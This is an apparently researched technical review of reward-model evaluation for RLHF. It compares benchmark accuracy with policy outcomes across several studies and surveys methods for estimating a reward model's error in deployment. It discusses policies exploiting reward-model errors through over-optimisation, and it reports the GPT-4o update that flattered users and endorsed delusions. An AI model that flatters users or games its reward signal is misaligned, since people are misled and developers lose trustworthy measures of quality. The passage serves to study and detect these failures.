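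Malik and colleagues tested a more varied set of 113 reward models. They generated 16 responses to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not yet on preferences. Each reward model then selected one response per prompt. The prompts came from seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. Across the reward models, the average score of the selected responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

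This strong result must come partly from the similarity of the two tasks. In a RewardBench 2 item, the reward model usually has to pick the one correct response among four, and in best-of-16 on a mathematics test it has to pick a correct response among sixteen. The correlations for individual domains fit this explanation. The Math domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well, while Focus and Ties, which involve skills that the seven tests don't directly measure, were weaker predictors. Factuality had the highest correlation with the overall result, perhaps because factual errors lower scores on many kinds of test.

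### From best-of-n to PPO

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the correlation was lower with PPO than with best-of-n (0.61 against 0.75), as was the average reciprocal rank of the most accurate reward model's policy (0.52 against 0.63). They attribute this to the stability of best-of-n, which only selects among responses the starting policy already produces. PPO changes the policy at every step, so a small difference between two reward models early in training can lead to very different responses later.

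The PPO correlation is uncertain. The main experiment used no KL penalty, and a later comparison with the same reward models gave a correlation of 0.48 without a penalty and 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. Wen and colleagues conclude that a moderate penalty makes accuracy more predictive. But the two estimates without a penalty differed by 0.13, so an increase of 0.19 is weak evidence for the penalty's effect.

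Malik and colleagues' experiment is the cleanest comparison of the two optimisers because both parts used the same benchmark and starting policy. They ran PPO with 17 reward models, all of which used the policy's tokenizer (the program that divides text into the units a model reads). The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and 60.3 when trained instead with DPO on similar preference data. The best PPO run scored slightly higher than the DPO run.

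The weakest reward models produced worse policies, so a low benchmark score was a useful warning. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that performed close to the DPO policy. Over most of the range that a developer would consider, the benchmark did not predict which reward model would produce the best policy. The differences between these policies may be slightly smaller than in ordinary use, because Malik and colleagues report each policy's best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings, which hides any decline later in training.

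### The lineage effect

The plateau held only when the reward model and the policy came from the same model lineage. Malik and colleagues got much worse results when they trained the Tulu policy with reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though these were among the highest scorers on RewardBench 2. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, so they differ only in the later stages of training. There was also a weaker mismatch in prompts, where a reward model trained only on the Skywork data did badly when PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. The losses remained when they reduced the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325.

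The researchers don't establish why lineage matters. In a separate test with 977 prompts, reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or a close relative of it, higher than other reward models did. This could affect PPO, but the preference was small and the test doesn't connect it to the losses. The researchers advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

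The advice is sensible for a setup like theirs, but the effect doesn't seem to be universal. Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with different reward models, and its gold reward rose by an average of 2.20 with the four built on Qwen and 2.19 with the six built on Llama. All 13 of their reward models also raised the gold reward of an OLMo policy, though none came from the OLMo family. Both results can be right, because a gold reward might miss drops in performance that would show up on tests of mathematics or coding.

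### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues chose reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from about 31 to 84. They trained each of four small policies with each reward model, using RLOO and prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They ran each combination three times and measured how much the policy's average score from ArmoRM, the gold reward model, rose. The gains were nearly the same on held-out prompts as on the training prompts.

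Ranking accuracy on pairs from the training data, with labels from ArmoRM, barely predicted these gains. For example, internlm2-1.8b-reward had an accuracy of 82.8%, the sixth highest of the 13 reward models. It produced the largest gain of any reward model for the OLMo policy, 0.28. But when the smaller Llama policy was trained with it, the gold reward fell by 1.95, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained policy to the starting one in fewer than 1% of comparisons. The Qwen policy also became much worse. The accuracy figure is the same for every policy, so it could not have predicted both the gain for OLMo and the losses for Llama and Qwen.

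A prediction therefore has to account for how widely the reward model's scores vary over the policy's own responses and what kind of mistakes the reward model makes on them.

### Low reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy-gradient training is slow when the policy's responses to a prompt all receive similar scores. A simple model of the policy shows why. Give each response $y$ its own adjustable number, called a logit, so that a higher logit means a higher probability. Under very small training steps, the logit changes at the rate

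$$\pi(y)\,A(y), \qquad A(y) = r(y) - V,$$

where $V$ is the policy's average learned reward. $A(y)$ is the advantage of the response, meaning how far its score is above the average. The average learned reward then rises at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2 A(y)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)A(y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r).$$

The inequality holds because no probability is greater than one. The right-hand side is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses, so a small variance limits the speed of training.

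Suppose a policy produces a good and a bad response equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank the pair correctly, and best-of-n would select the same responses with either. But under policy-gradient training, the true reward initially rises 100 times more slowly with the second.

If all of a reward model's scores are too close together, the developer can rescale them. Shang and colleagues did this by giving the scores in each batch the same mean and spread, so their results can't be due to differences in overall scale. But rescaling a whole batch doesn't help if a reward model separates responses well on some prompts and poorly on others. The variance of the scores also depends on which policy wrote the responses. A reward model may achieve high benchmark accuracy by separating correct answers from nonsensical ones, but give nearly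 the same score to all the adequate answers that a particular policy writes, so that the policy learns little from it.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy also weights every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues instead classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, according to their effect on the true reward during training.

The most familiar harmful error is a top score for a bad response, which can make the policy converge on that response. A middling score can also be harmful if the policy already produces the bad response often, because training may then stall there. An error is usually harmless if the policy almost never produces the response. It is also usually harmless if the response scores below the policy's average, because training generally makes such responses less probable.

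An error can be beneficial if it gives a mediocre response a low score. In one of Shang and colleagues' examples, a policy has five possible responses. The best is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and three bad ones −1 each. The policy initially writes the mediocre response half the time and the best one 5% of the time. The last two columns show the initial rate of change of each logit, $\pi(y)A(y)$, first with the true reward and then with a reward that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1.

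| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Change with the true reward | Change with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1.0 | +0.050 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.400 | −0.050 |
| Each bad one | 15% | −1.0 | −0.150 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best response's because the policy produces it ten times as often. A response becomes more probable only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. That average rises at 0.135, so the best response at first becomes less probable. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre response, $V$ approaches 0.8 and the mediocre response's advantage approaches zero. The best response still has a positive advantage, but its probability is now so small that training hardly changes it. With the error, only the best response has a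 positive advantage, so it becomes more probable from the start.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. This helpful reward model would fail every benchmark comparison between the mediocre response and a bad one.

The theorem covers a single prompt with exact gradients and assumes that the responses share no features. If the best and the mediocre response share many features, raising the probability of one tends to raise the other's too, so the mediocre response may not be an obstacle. Many good and fairly good answers in ordinary language seem likely to share many features, so the benefit in real training is probably smaller than in the example.

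There is some evidence of stalling in language models. Shang and colleagues asked a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When the reward gave half credit for each constraint, the policy could end up learning only the easier one. With a reward for satisfying both at once, the policy learned both in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked well even when one constraint started out much easier.

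### Harm-aware accuracy

Nobody can sort a real reward model's errors into these three kinds without knowing the true reward. Shang and colleagues instead identify some errors that are unlikely to be harmful. For $m$ comparisons, each with a preferred response $y_i^+$ and rejected responses $y_{i,k}^-$, they define harm-aware accuracy as

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb 1\Big[\max_k r(x_i,y_{i,k}^-)<\max\big\{r(x_i,y_i^+),\,\bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big],$$

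where $\bar V(x_i)$ is the average score of ten responses that the starting policy writes to the prompt. Without $\bar V$, this is ordinary ranking accuracy. With it, a misranked comparison counts as correct if every rejected response scores below the policy's average.

In the jumper example, suppose a reward model gives the cold-water answer 0.4 and the hot wash 0.6. If the policy's responses average 0.9, the measure does not count the mistake, because training should make the hot wash less probable anyway. If they average 0.5, the measure counts it. With the higher average, the measure can miss a harmful error. If the cold-water answer is the best one available, its below-average score makes that answer less probable too.

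The table gives Spearman correlations with the gain in gold reward, calculated from the published results for the 13 reward models. The last column uses accuracy on RewardBench 2, with ArmoRM's labels and without the Ties domain.

| Starting policy | Accuracy, training data | Harm-aware accuracy, training data | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
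| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy was the better predictor for the two Llama policies and made almost no difference for the other two. For the Qwen policy, it was never more than 0.4 percentage points above ordinary accuracy. This policy is a base model without instruction training, so its own responses presumably scored too low for the measure to discount many errors. Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to comparisons whose responses the policy would rarely write, but this did not help consistently.

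With only 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation must exceed about 0.56 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the correlation of −0.9 does, so the evidence for gains from harm-aware accuracy is tentative.

Harm-aware accuracy was also a mixed guide to choosing a reward model. For both Llama policies, the reward model that scored highest on it produced the largest gain of all 13, while the one with the highest ordinary accuracy produced a gain 26% smaller for the larger policy and 18% smaller for the smaller policy. For the OLMo policy, choosing by harm-aware accuracy gave a gain 22% below the best, compared with 16% below when choosing by ordinary accuracy. The correct choice for the larger Llama policy depended on a lead in harm-aware accuracy of 0.4 percentage points, or two of the 500 prompts.

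### Which comparisons to test on

RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor than the training data for all four policies, and for the OLMo policy its ranking of the reward models was almost exactly the reverse of how well they trained the policy. The reward model with the highest published score, 84.1, was among the four worst at training each policy, while the one with the lowest, 30.6, was among the three best for all except the Qwen policy. Shang and colleagues conclude that developers should test reward models on prompts similar to those they will use to train the policy.

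Wen and colleagues found partial support for this advice when they used GPT-4o to paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts and left the optimisation prompts unchanged. Paraphrasing had little effect on the correlation under best-of-n, but under PPO the correlation fell steadily as the share of paraphrased prompts rose.

Wen and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for each type of prompt. Under best-of-n, the quality of the selected mathematics responses correlated at 0.61 with the reward model's accuracy on mathematics, but at only 0.24 to 0.34 with its accuracy on the other types. Under PPO, the policy's quality in mathematics correlated at only 0.15 with the reward model's accuracy on mathematics. The researchers suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO, since all types change the same policy. Testing on the same type of prompt therefore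 improves prediction more clearly for best-of-n than for PPO.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, testing on responses from the policy that the developer will optimise gave the highest correlation of four response sources under PPO (0.65) but the lowest under best-of-n (0.64). RewardBench's original mixture of responses gave 0.75 under best-of-n.

The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The most predictive comparisons were between middling and poor responses for best-of-n, and between excellent and middling ones for PPO. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model eventually has to distinguish mostly between good responses and better ones. The result supports testing reward models separately on high-quality responses if they will be used for policy-gradient training.

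Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO, but these increases are smaller than the variation between samples of test responses. Ranking five responses also takes more labels. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of pairwise labels and added realistic noise, extra responses still helped under best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage under PPO.

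### The range of reward models

The correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. Malik and colleagues' 113 models range from very weak to very strong, and a benchmark can easily separate those extremes. If best-of-16 results follow a straight line in the benchmark score with the same scatter everywhere, a correlation of 0.87 over the full range would fall to 0.66 among reward models whose scores are spread half as widely, and to 0.40 among those with a quarter of the spread. The ten highest scores in their table of existing and newly trained models are within about 4 points of each other, so a developer choosing among the top models should expect much less guidance from the benchmark than the full-range correlation suggests.

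A narrow range of accuracies probably also lowers the correlations for the training data in Shang and colleagues' experiment. The 13 accuracies run only from 77.8% to 86.4%, and each has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points because it was measured on 500 prompts. Using the same prompts for every model makes the comparisons somewhat more precise, but chance probably still explains some of the ranking.

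A narrow range of accuracies can't explain the negative correlations with RewardBench 2, where accuracies run from 39% to 74%. A mismatch in prompts can't fully explain them either. It can make a benchmark uninformative, which would bring the correlation towards zero, but a correlation of −0.9 means that some property of the high-scoring reward models was associated with smaller gains in the gold reward.

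### The measure of policy quality

The choice of gold reward is plausibly part of the explanation. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment for the smaller Llama policy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold model instead of ArmoRM. They kept the same dataset, optimiser, starting policy and 12 of the 13 reward models. On the training data, the correlation between accuracy and gain, calculated from their published results, rises from −0.1 to 0.8. For harm-aware accuracy, it rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

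The five best teachers in this version were the other five models in the Skywork V2 series, none of which had been in the top four with ArmoRM as the gold model. A reward model that resembles the gold model will agree with its labels and also train policies that the gold model rates highly, which raises the correlation. Without the five Skywork models, the correlation for ordinary accuracy is about 0.5, still much higher than −0.1, although eight reward models are too few for a firm conclusion. The gains also varied far more between runs than they had with ArmoRM. The low correlations in the main experiment are therefore partly due to the choice of ArmoRM as the gold model, and they don't prove that accuracy fails to predict what people would prefer.

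The ranking changes when a judge model replaces the gold reward. For the larger Llama policy, the most accurate reward model led to the lowest win rate against the starting policy (65%), and the least accurate led to the highest (77%). Each figure comes from a single training run. For the Qwen policy, 12 of the 13 reward models gave win rates between 92% and 97%, and only internlm2-1.8b-reward failed. This resembles the plateau in Malik and colleagues' results, where most reward models were good enough and the remaining differences were small.

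Human votes are closer to the outcome developers care about. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, by Frick and colleagues, uses them to compare policies trained with different reward models and to validate a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which combines human preferences with questions that have checkable answers. The paper also reported the negative relation, mentioned earlier, between RewardBench scores and results after RLHF among top models. It is an important check on the other studies because it doesn't depend on a gold model. But average human votes can hide a loss in a skill that few voters test, such as difficult mathematics.

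Other measures may predict policy quality better than label accuracy does. *R-Align* evaluates the reasons a reward model writes down as well as its final choice. On HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, label accuracy correlated at 0.366 with the quality of the trained policy, while the score based on the written reasons correlated at 0.947. Ma and colleagues also report that Personalized RewardBench predicts results after optimisation better than earlier benchmarks do. Both results come from small numbers of reward models, and both groups of researchers were testing their own measure. The 0.947 correlation could be considerably lower with other reward models, another policy or a different judge.

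## Methods for estimating deployment error directly

A developer with one reward model and one policy can estimate the reward model's error on the responses that the policy generates. The main difficulty is getting labels for those responses, and the methods differ mostly in where the labels come from.

| Method | Responses | Source of labels | Quantity estimated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
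| On-policy relabelling | New, from several stages of training | People | Ranking accuracy and policy quality | Cost, and flaws in people's judgement |
| Split-data reward models | New | A second reward model | Overrating peculiar to one half of the data | Errors that both halves share |
| Gold-reward simulation | New | A stronger reward model | Error relative to that model | The gold model's own errors |
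| Importance weighting | Old, from the starting policy | People, in the past | Error under the new policy | Few usable labels after a large change |
| Prediction-powered inference | New | People for a few, a judge model for all | Error relative to people | Little gain from a poor judge model |
| Disagreement among models | New | Nobody | A lower limit on the average error | Errors that the models share |
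| Answer keys | New | A program | Error on tasks with known answers | Most tasks have no key |

### Fresh labels at several stages of training

The most direct method is to save copies of the policy during training and ask people to compare the copies' responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) calls this a rigorous but slow and expensive way to study a reward model's robustness.

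A developer could save the initial policy and four later snapshots, the last being the one users will get, then draw 1,250 prompts at random from real use and have each of the five policies write two responses to every prompt. Annotators pick the better response in each pair without seeing the reward model's scores. The reward model's ranking accuracy at each stage is the share of that policy's pairs in which it scores the annotators' choice higher. For best-of-$n$, each response in a pair is the highest-scoring response from a separate pool of $n$, which takes more compute but no more labels.

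The number of labels needed depends on the smallest fall in accuracy the developer wants to detect. With 1,250 labels per stage, a standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70%. About 330 labels per stage give the same chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 65%.

The reward model's accuracy can fall on selected responses while their true reward rises, as in the earlier example with normal errors, so lower accuracy doesn't prove that training has gone wrong. Annotators should also compare each later snapshot's responses with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. With 400 of these comparisons per snapshot, the margin of error on the snapshot's win rate is about 5 percentage points. If the reward model's scores imply a rising win rate while the win rate from annotators' labels stalls or falls, the policy is over-optimised.

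Annotators may also disagree more as the responses improve, so a second annotator should label 200 of the pairs at each stage. Suppose two annotators agree on 62.5% of pairs. If all pairs are equally contentious, the earlier formula for noisy labels implies that 75% of annotators prefer the more popular response. A measured accuracy of 65% then means the reward model picks the more popular response 80% of the time. The whole protocol takes 8,850 labels.

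Bai and colleagues' measurements show why the extra comparisons are useful. Their final reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the early policies, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from policies trained by reinforcement learning. It had trained on all three kinds of data, so the drop isn't simply due to unfamiliar responses. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of telling good responses apart.

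They also converted the reward model's scores into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players, with one unit of score worth about 174 points. The ratings predicted from scores during training were much higher than the ratings from crowdworkers who chatted with the snapshots. A significant part of the gap arose because the conversations were different. During training, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written, while in the crowdworkers' tests the snapshots had written all the earlier responses too. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations, its ratings were closer to theirs. An estimate of deployment error can therefore be wrong even if the responses come from the right policy, because the prompts may come from the wrong source.

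Fresh labels go out of date as training continues, and *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes collecting on-policy preferences repeatedly as often intractable for human annotators. The developer also has to set aside some of the new labels at random, because a label that has trained the reward model can't give a fair estimate of its error. This leaves fewer new labels for training, where they help. Bai and colleagues compared two training sets of about 44,000 comparisons each, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the set that included comparisons of optimised responses.

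### Two reward models from separate halves of the data

Bai and colleagues also used a check that needs no new labels. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then optimised policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and scored the responses with the other. For all seven, the two reward models' scores agreed closely early in training and later diverged, with the model not used for optimisation giving the lower score.

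Suppose the two reward models' scores are

$$r_1 = r + b + e_1, \qquad r_2 = r + b + e_2,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that both models make, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors specific to each half of the data. The average gap on the policy's responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1 - r_2] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[e_1] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[e_2].$$

Training against $r_1$ favours responses with a high $e_1$, so the gap grows. It also favours responses with a high $b$, but $b$ cancels out of the gap.

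In the example with normal errors, suppose the two reward models share half of their error variance. Best-of-16 with the first model then raises its learned reward by 2.50, of which 1.25 is true reward, 0.62 is shared error and 0.62 is the first model's own error. The gain measured by the second model is 1.87. The developer would conclude that the first model overstates the gain by 0.62, but the actual overstatement is 1.25.

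The two reward models are likely to share errors because they usually have the same annotators, instructions and pretrained model. If the annotators favour long answers, both models will learn to favour them, however the developer splits the data. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive because the two models may have "correlated robustness failures". A narrow gap is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is accurate, although a wide gap is good evidence of over-optimisation.

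This method also has practical problems. The scores of separate reward models have no common zero, so Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on a held-out dataset. Each reward model is also trained on only half the data, so the estimate describes a weaker model than one trained on all of it. A developer who then trains a final reward model on all the comparisons has no independent half left to check it with.

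### The same limit in gold-reward simulations

Researchers with a gold reward can label on-policy responses without human judges, so they can measure the error as often as they like. Razin and colleagues, for example, used a strong reward model as the gold reward and reported accuracy separately for responses from the initial policy and from the UltraFeedback dataset.

But the simulation can't detect errors that the reward model shares with the gold model, and a reward model trained on the gold model's labels will tend to copy its errors.

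*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) used a Skywork reward model as its gold standard. An earlier version of that model did worse than chance on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. A policy that learned to write elaborate wrong answers could therefore have scored well in such a simulation. The paper repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, and the methods ranked in the same order. The result therefore depends less on one gold model, but the judge is still a language model.

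### Reweighting old labels

Developers often have many human labels for pairs from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Importance weighting uses these labels to estimate the error under a new policy $\pi$, by giving more weight to pairs that the new policy is more likely to write. Ackermann and colleagues derive the weight

$$w(x,y^+,y^-) = \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}.$$

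The distribution of prompts and the judges' probability of preferring $y^+$ are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The estimated deployment error is the weighted share of mistakes, $\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb 1[\text{mistake}_i]/\sum_i w_i$.

If a few pairs have very large weights, the estimate depends almost entirely on them. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

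which is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. If annotators label single responses (as acceptable or not, say), the usable fraction of the labels is about $1/C$, where $C$ is the coverage measure from the discussion of optimised responses. For best-of-n, the usable fraction is therefore $(2n-1)/n^2$. For pairs, each weight is the product of two ratios, so the developer has to square the fraction. The table assumes 1,865 labels, the number of prompts in RewardBench 2.

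| $n$ | Usable fraction of single responses | Effective number of responses | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.8% | 816 | 357 |
| 16 | 12.1% | 226 | 27 |
| 64 | 3.1% | 58 | 2 |

The method is therefore practical for best-of-4, and perhaps for best-of-16 with single-response labels. It usually works less well for policy-gradient training, which puts no limit on the weights. If the log weights are normally distributed, the usable fraction of single responses is $e^{-2K}$ at a divergence of $K$ nats. The effective number of responses is about 50 at 1.8 nats, the divergence of best-of-16, and less than one at 5 nats.

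Ackermann and colleagues used the weights to retrain a reward model, not to estimate its error. To reduce variance, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that is a million times more probable under the new policy gets a weight only 1.4% above that of a pair whose probability hasn't changed. In one summarisation experiment, the policy's win rate according to the gold model rose from 59.6% with ordinary PPO to 68.6% with one round of retraining. However, it reached 67.5% with the original reward model when they only changed the KL penalty to measure divergence from a recent policy instead of the starting one. With one run per method, these results are weak evidence that the weights themselves corrected the reward model. Weights this flat would be useless for estimating deployment error, because the weighted error would be almost the same as the unweighted error on the old pairs.

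Importance weighting can also fail when the effective sample size is high. In an earlier example, the starting policy wrote a worthless response once in a million tries and the new policy wrote it 90% of the time. A sample of 1,865 old responses would have only a 0.2% chance of containing the worthless one. Without it, all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 1,865, and the estimate misses the failure. The average weight is still a warning sign, since it should be about 1 and is 0.1 here.

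The formula also requires the probability of each response under the policy that wrote it, which Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. This requirement rules out most public benchmarks, which mix responses from many models.

### A few human labels and many model labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of labels from a language-model judge. Suppose people label $m$ on-policy pairs, and the judge labels those pairs and $N$ others. Let $Y$ be 1 if the reward model disagrees with the human label and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the same for the judge's label. The estimated error is

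$$\hat e = \bar Y_m + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_m),$$

where $\bar Y_m$ and $\bar f_m$ are averages over the $m$ pairs that people labelled, $\bar f_N$ is the average over the other pairs, and $\lambda$ controls how much the judge counts.

Suppose the reward model disagrees with people on 30% of 400 pairs. It disagrees with the judge on 21% of these pairs and on 22% of another 10,000. The 400 pairs are apparently a little easier than average, so the estimate should be slightly higher than 30%. If people and the judge disagree on 20% of pairs, the best $\lambda$ is 0.53 and the estimate is 30.5%. Using the judge's labels alone would give 22%, which is far too low.

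With the best $\lambda$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{m}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+m}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y$ and $f$. In the example, the 400 human labels and 10,400 judge labels are as precise as about 520 human labels alone. If the judge agreed with people on 95% of pairs and erred equally in both directions, they would be as precise as about 1,600. The gain therefore depends heavily on the judge's quality, and a mediocre judge saves very little work.

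Errors that the judge shares with the reward model make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the human labels correct for them. This is a major advantage over the split-data check. The correction requires both sets of pairs to come from the same deployment distribution, so human labels for the initial policy's responses can't correct the judge's mistakes on the final policy's responses.

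Developers may prefer to send people only the disputed pairs, but then the labels are no longer a random sample. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) correct for this by weighting each human label by the inverse of its probability of selection. If annotators label half of the disputed pairs and 5% of the others, each label on a disputed pair gets a weight of 2 and every other label gets 20. The probabilities may change as results arrive, as long as the developer records them.

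Sargent and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their method is at least as precise as the same estimator without the judge, and that an imperfect judge can't entirely replace random sampling of human preferences. In their synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. They use it to rank language models, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model if the goal is to estimate how often it disagrees with people. *ABC-Align* (2026) brings prediction-powered methods to alignment, and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) addresses the related problem of biased labels from AI judges.

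### Disagreement among reward models

With no labels at all, a developer can still train several reward models and measure how often they rank the same on-policy pair differently. When two models disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share $D$ of pairs, their average error is therefore

$$\bar e = \frac{D}{2} + P(\text{both wrong}).$$

Half the rate at which two reward models disagree is a lower limit on their average error. The rest of the error is the share of pairs that both models get wrong, which nobody can measure without labels. Suppose two equally accurate models disagree on 32% of pairs, so the lower limit is 16%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4% of pairs and the average error is 20%. If both are wrong on 14% of pairs, the average error is 30%.

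The developer could measure how often both models are wrong on a labelled benchmark and assume the same rate in deployment. Optimisation makes this assumption doubtful. A policy trained against the average score of several reward models will tend to find responses that they all overrate, so the models can disagree less while their error rises. Yang, Fu and colleagues also warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

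Disagreement is more useful for deciding which pairs people should label. Combining it with weights like those Sargent and colleagues use can make human labelling more efficient without treating agreement as proof of accuracy.

### Checking every response against an answer key

On mathematics problems with known answers, a program can label every response during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used this to follow a reward model's error through whole training runs. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 100 steps with 256 responses per step, or 25,600 on-policy responses per run. The reward came from a 26-billion-parameter model that estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. The labels from the answer key did not influence training.

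Before training, Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted the probabilities with two parameters, which they fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models. A reward is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration, they sorted the responses into ten groups by predicted probability, then averaged the absolute difference between the predicted and actual share of correct answers in each group. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge that was built on the same pretrained model and takes its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions.

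The reward–truth gap, the average reward minus the share of correct answers, stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 throughout the run, so the reward model slightly underrated the policy and there was no sign of growing exploitation. For the ordinary judge, the gap was between −0.09 and −0.13.

The results were worse in another 50-step run, which trained the policy only on 1,758 hard problems that it mostly failed at the start. The reward model still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but it put the average probability of a correct answer at 0.28, when only 17% of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor had fitted the two parameters to answers of mixed difficulty, and the adjustment did not carry over to the hard problems. On-policy calibration on one set of prompts therefore does not guarantee calibration on another, even within mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest adjusting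 the probabilities again with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

The better-calibrated reward did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with this reward, compared with 75.5% with the ordinary judge. The difference could be due to chance, and each type of reward had only one run. The policy was small, training was short, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built the reward model, so these results need independent replication with larger policies and longer runs.

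The method also extends only to tasks that have an answer key. Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks for AI agents may have several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context or preference. A request for a note of condolence, for example, has no single right response that a program could look up. Deployment error is therefore easiest to measure on tasks where a learned reward is least necessary, because the developer can train directly on the answer key. Even on those tasks, a key normally checks only the final answer, not whether the explanation was clear or honest.

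### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them. According to VentureBeat (2025), users said it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI published a short statement on 29 April and a longer account on 2 May, which Willison (2025) compared to a good post-mortem of a technical outage.

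In the longer account, OpenAI says that its offline evaluations, especially those of behaviour, had generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can favour agreeable responses.

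The case concerns a whole model, not a reward model alone. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it presents its explanation as a belief, not the result of a controlled experiment. We therefore can't tell from the account how much of the fault came from reward model errors, or how accurate any reward model had been on a benchmark.

The A/B test of GPT‑4o shows a weakness of on-policy labels. It used real prompts, the finished policy and human judges, as direct estimation requires, yet the result favoured a sycophantic model. If users enjoy flattery when they read it, more of the same votes would only have confirmed that they liked the model. Developers therefore need judges who look for specific faults, such as praise for a bad plan, as well as judges who say which response they prefer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised more ways for users to test models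 before release and evaluations of a wider range of problems.

### Errors too rare for a sample

All these methods estimate averages, and an average over a sample small enough to label gives almost no information about very rare errors. If annotators label 1,250 responses and find no dangerous one, the 95% upper limit on the rate of dangerous responses is about $3/1{,}250$, or 0.24%. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a day could still produce 2,400 dangerous responses daily. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 labeled responses, none of them dangerous.

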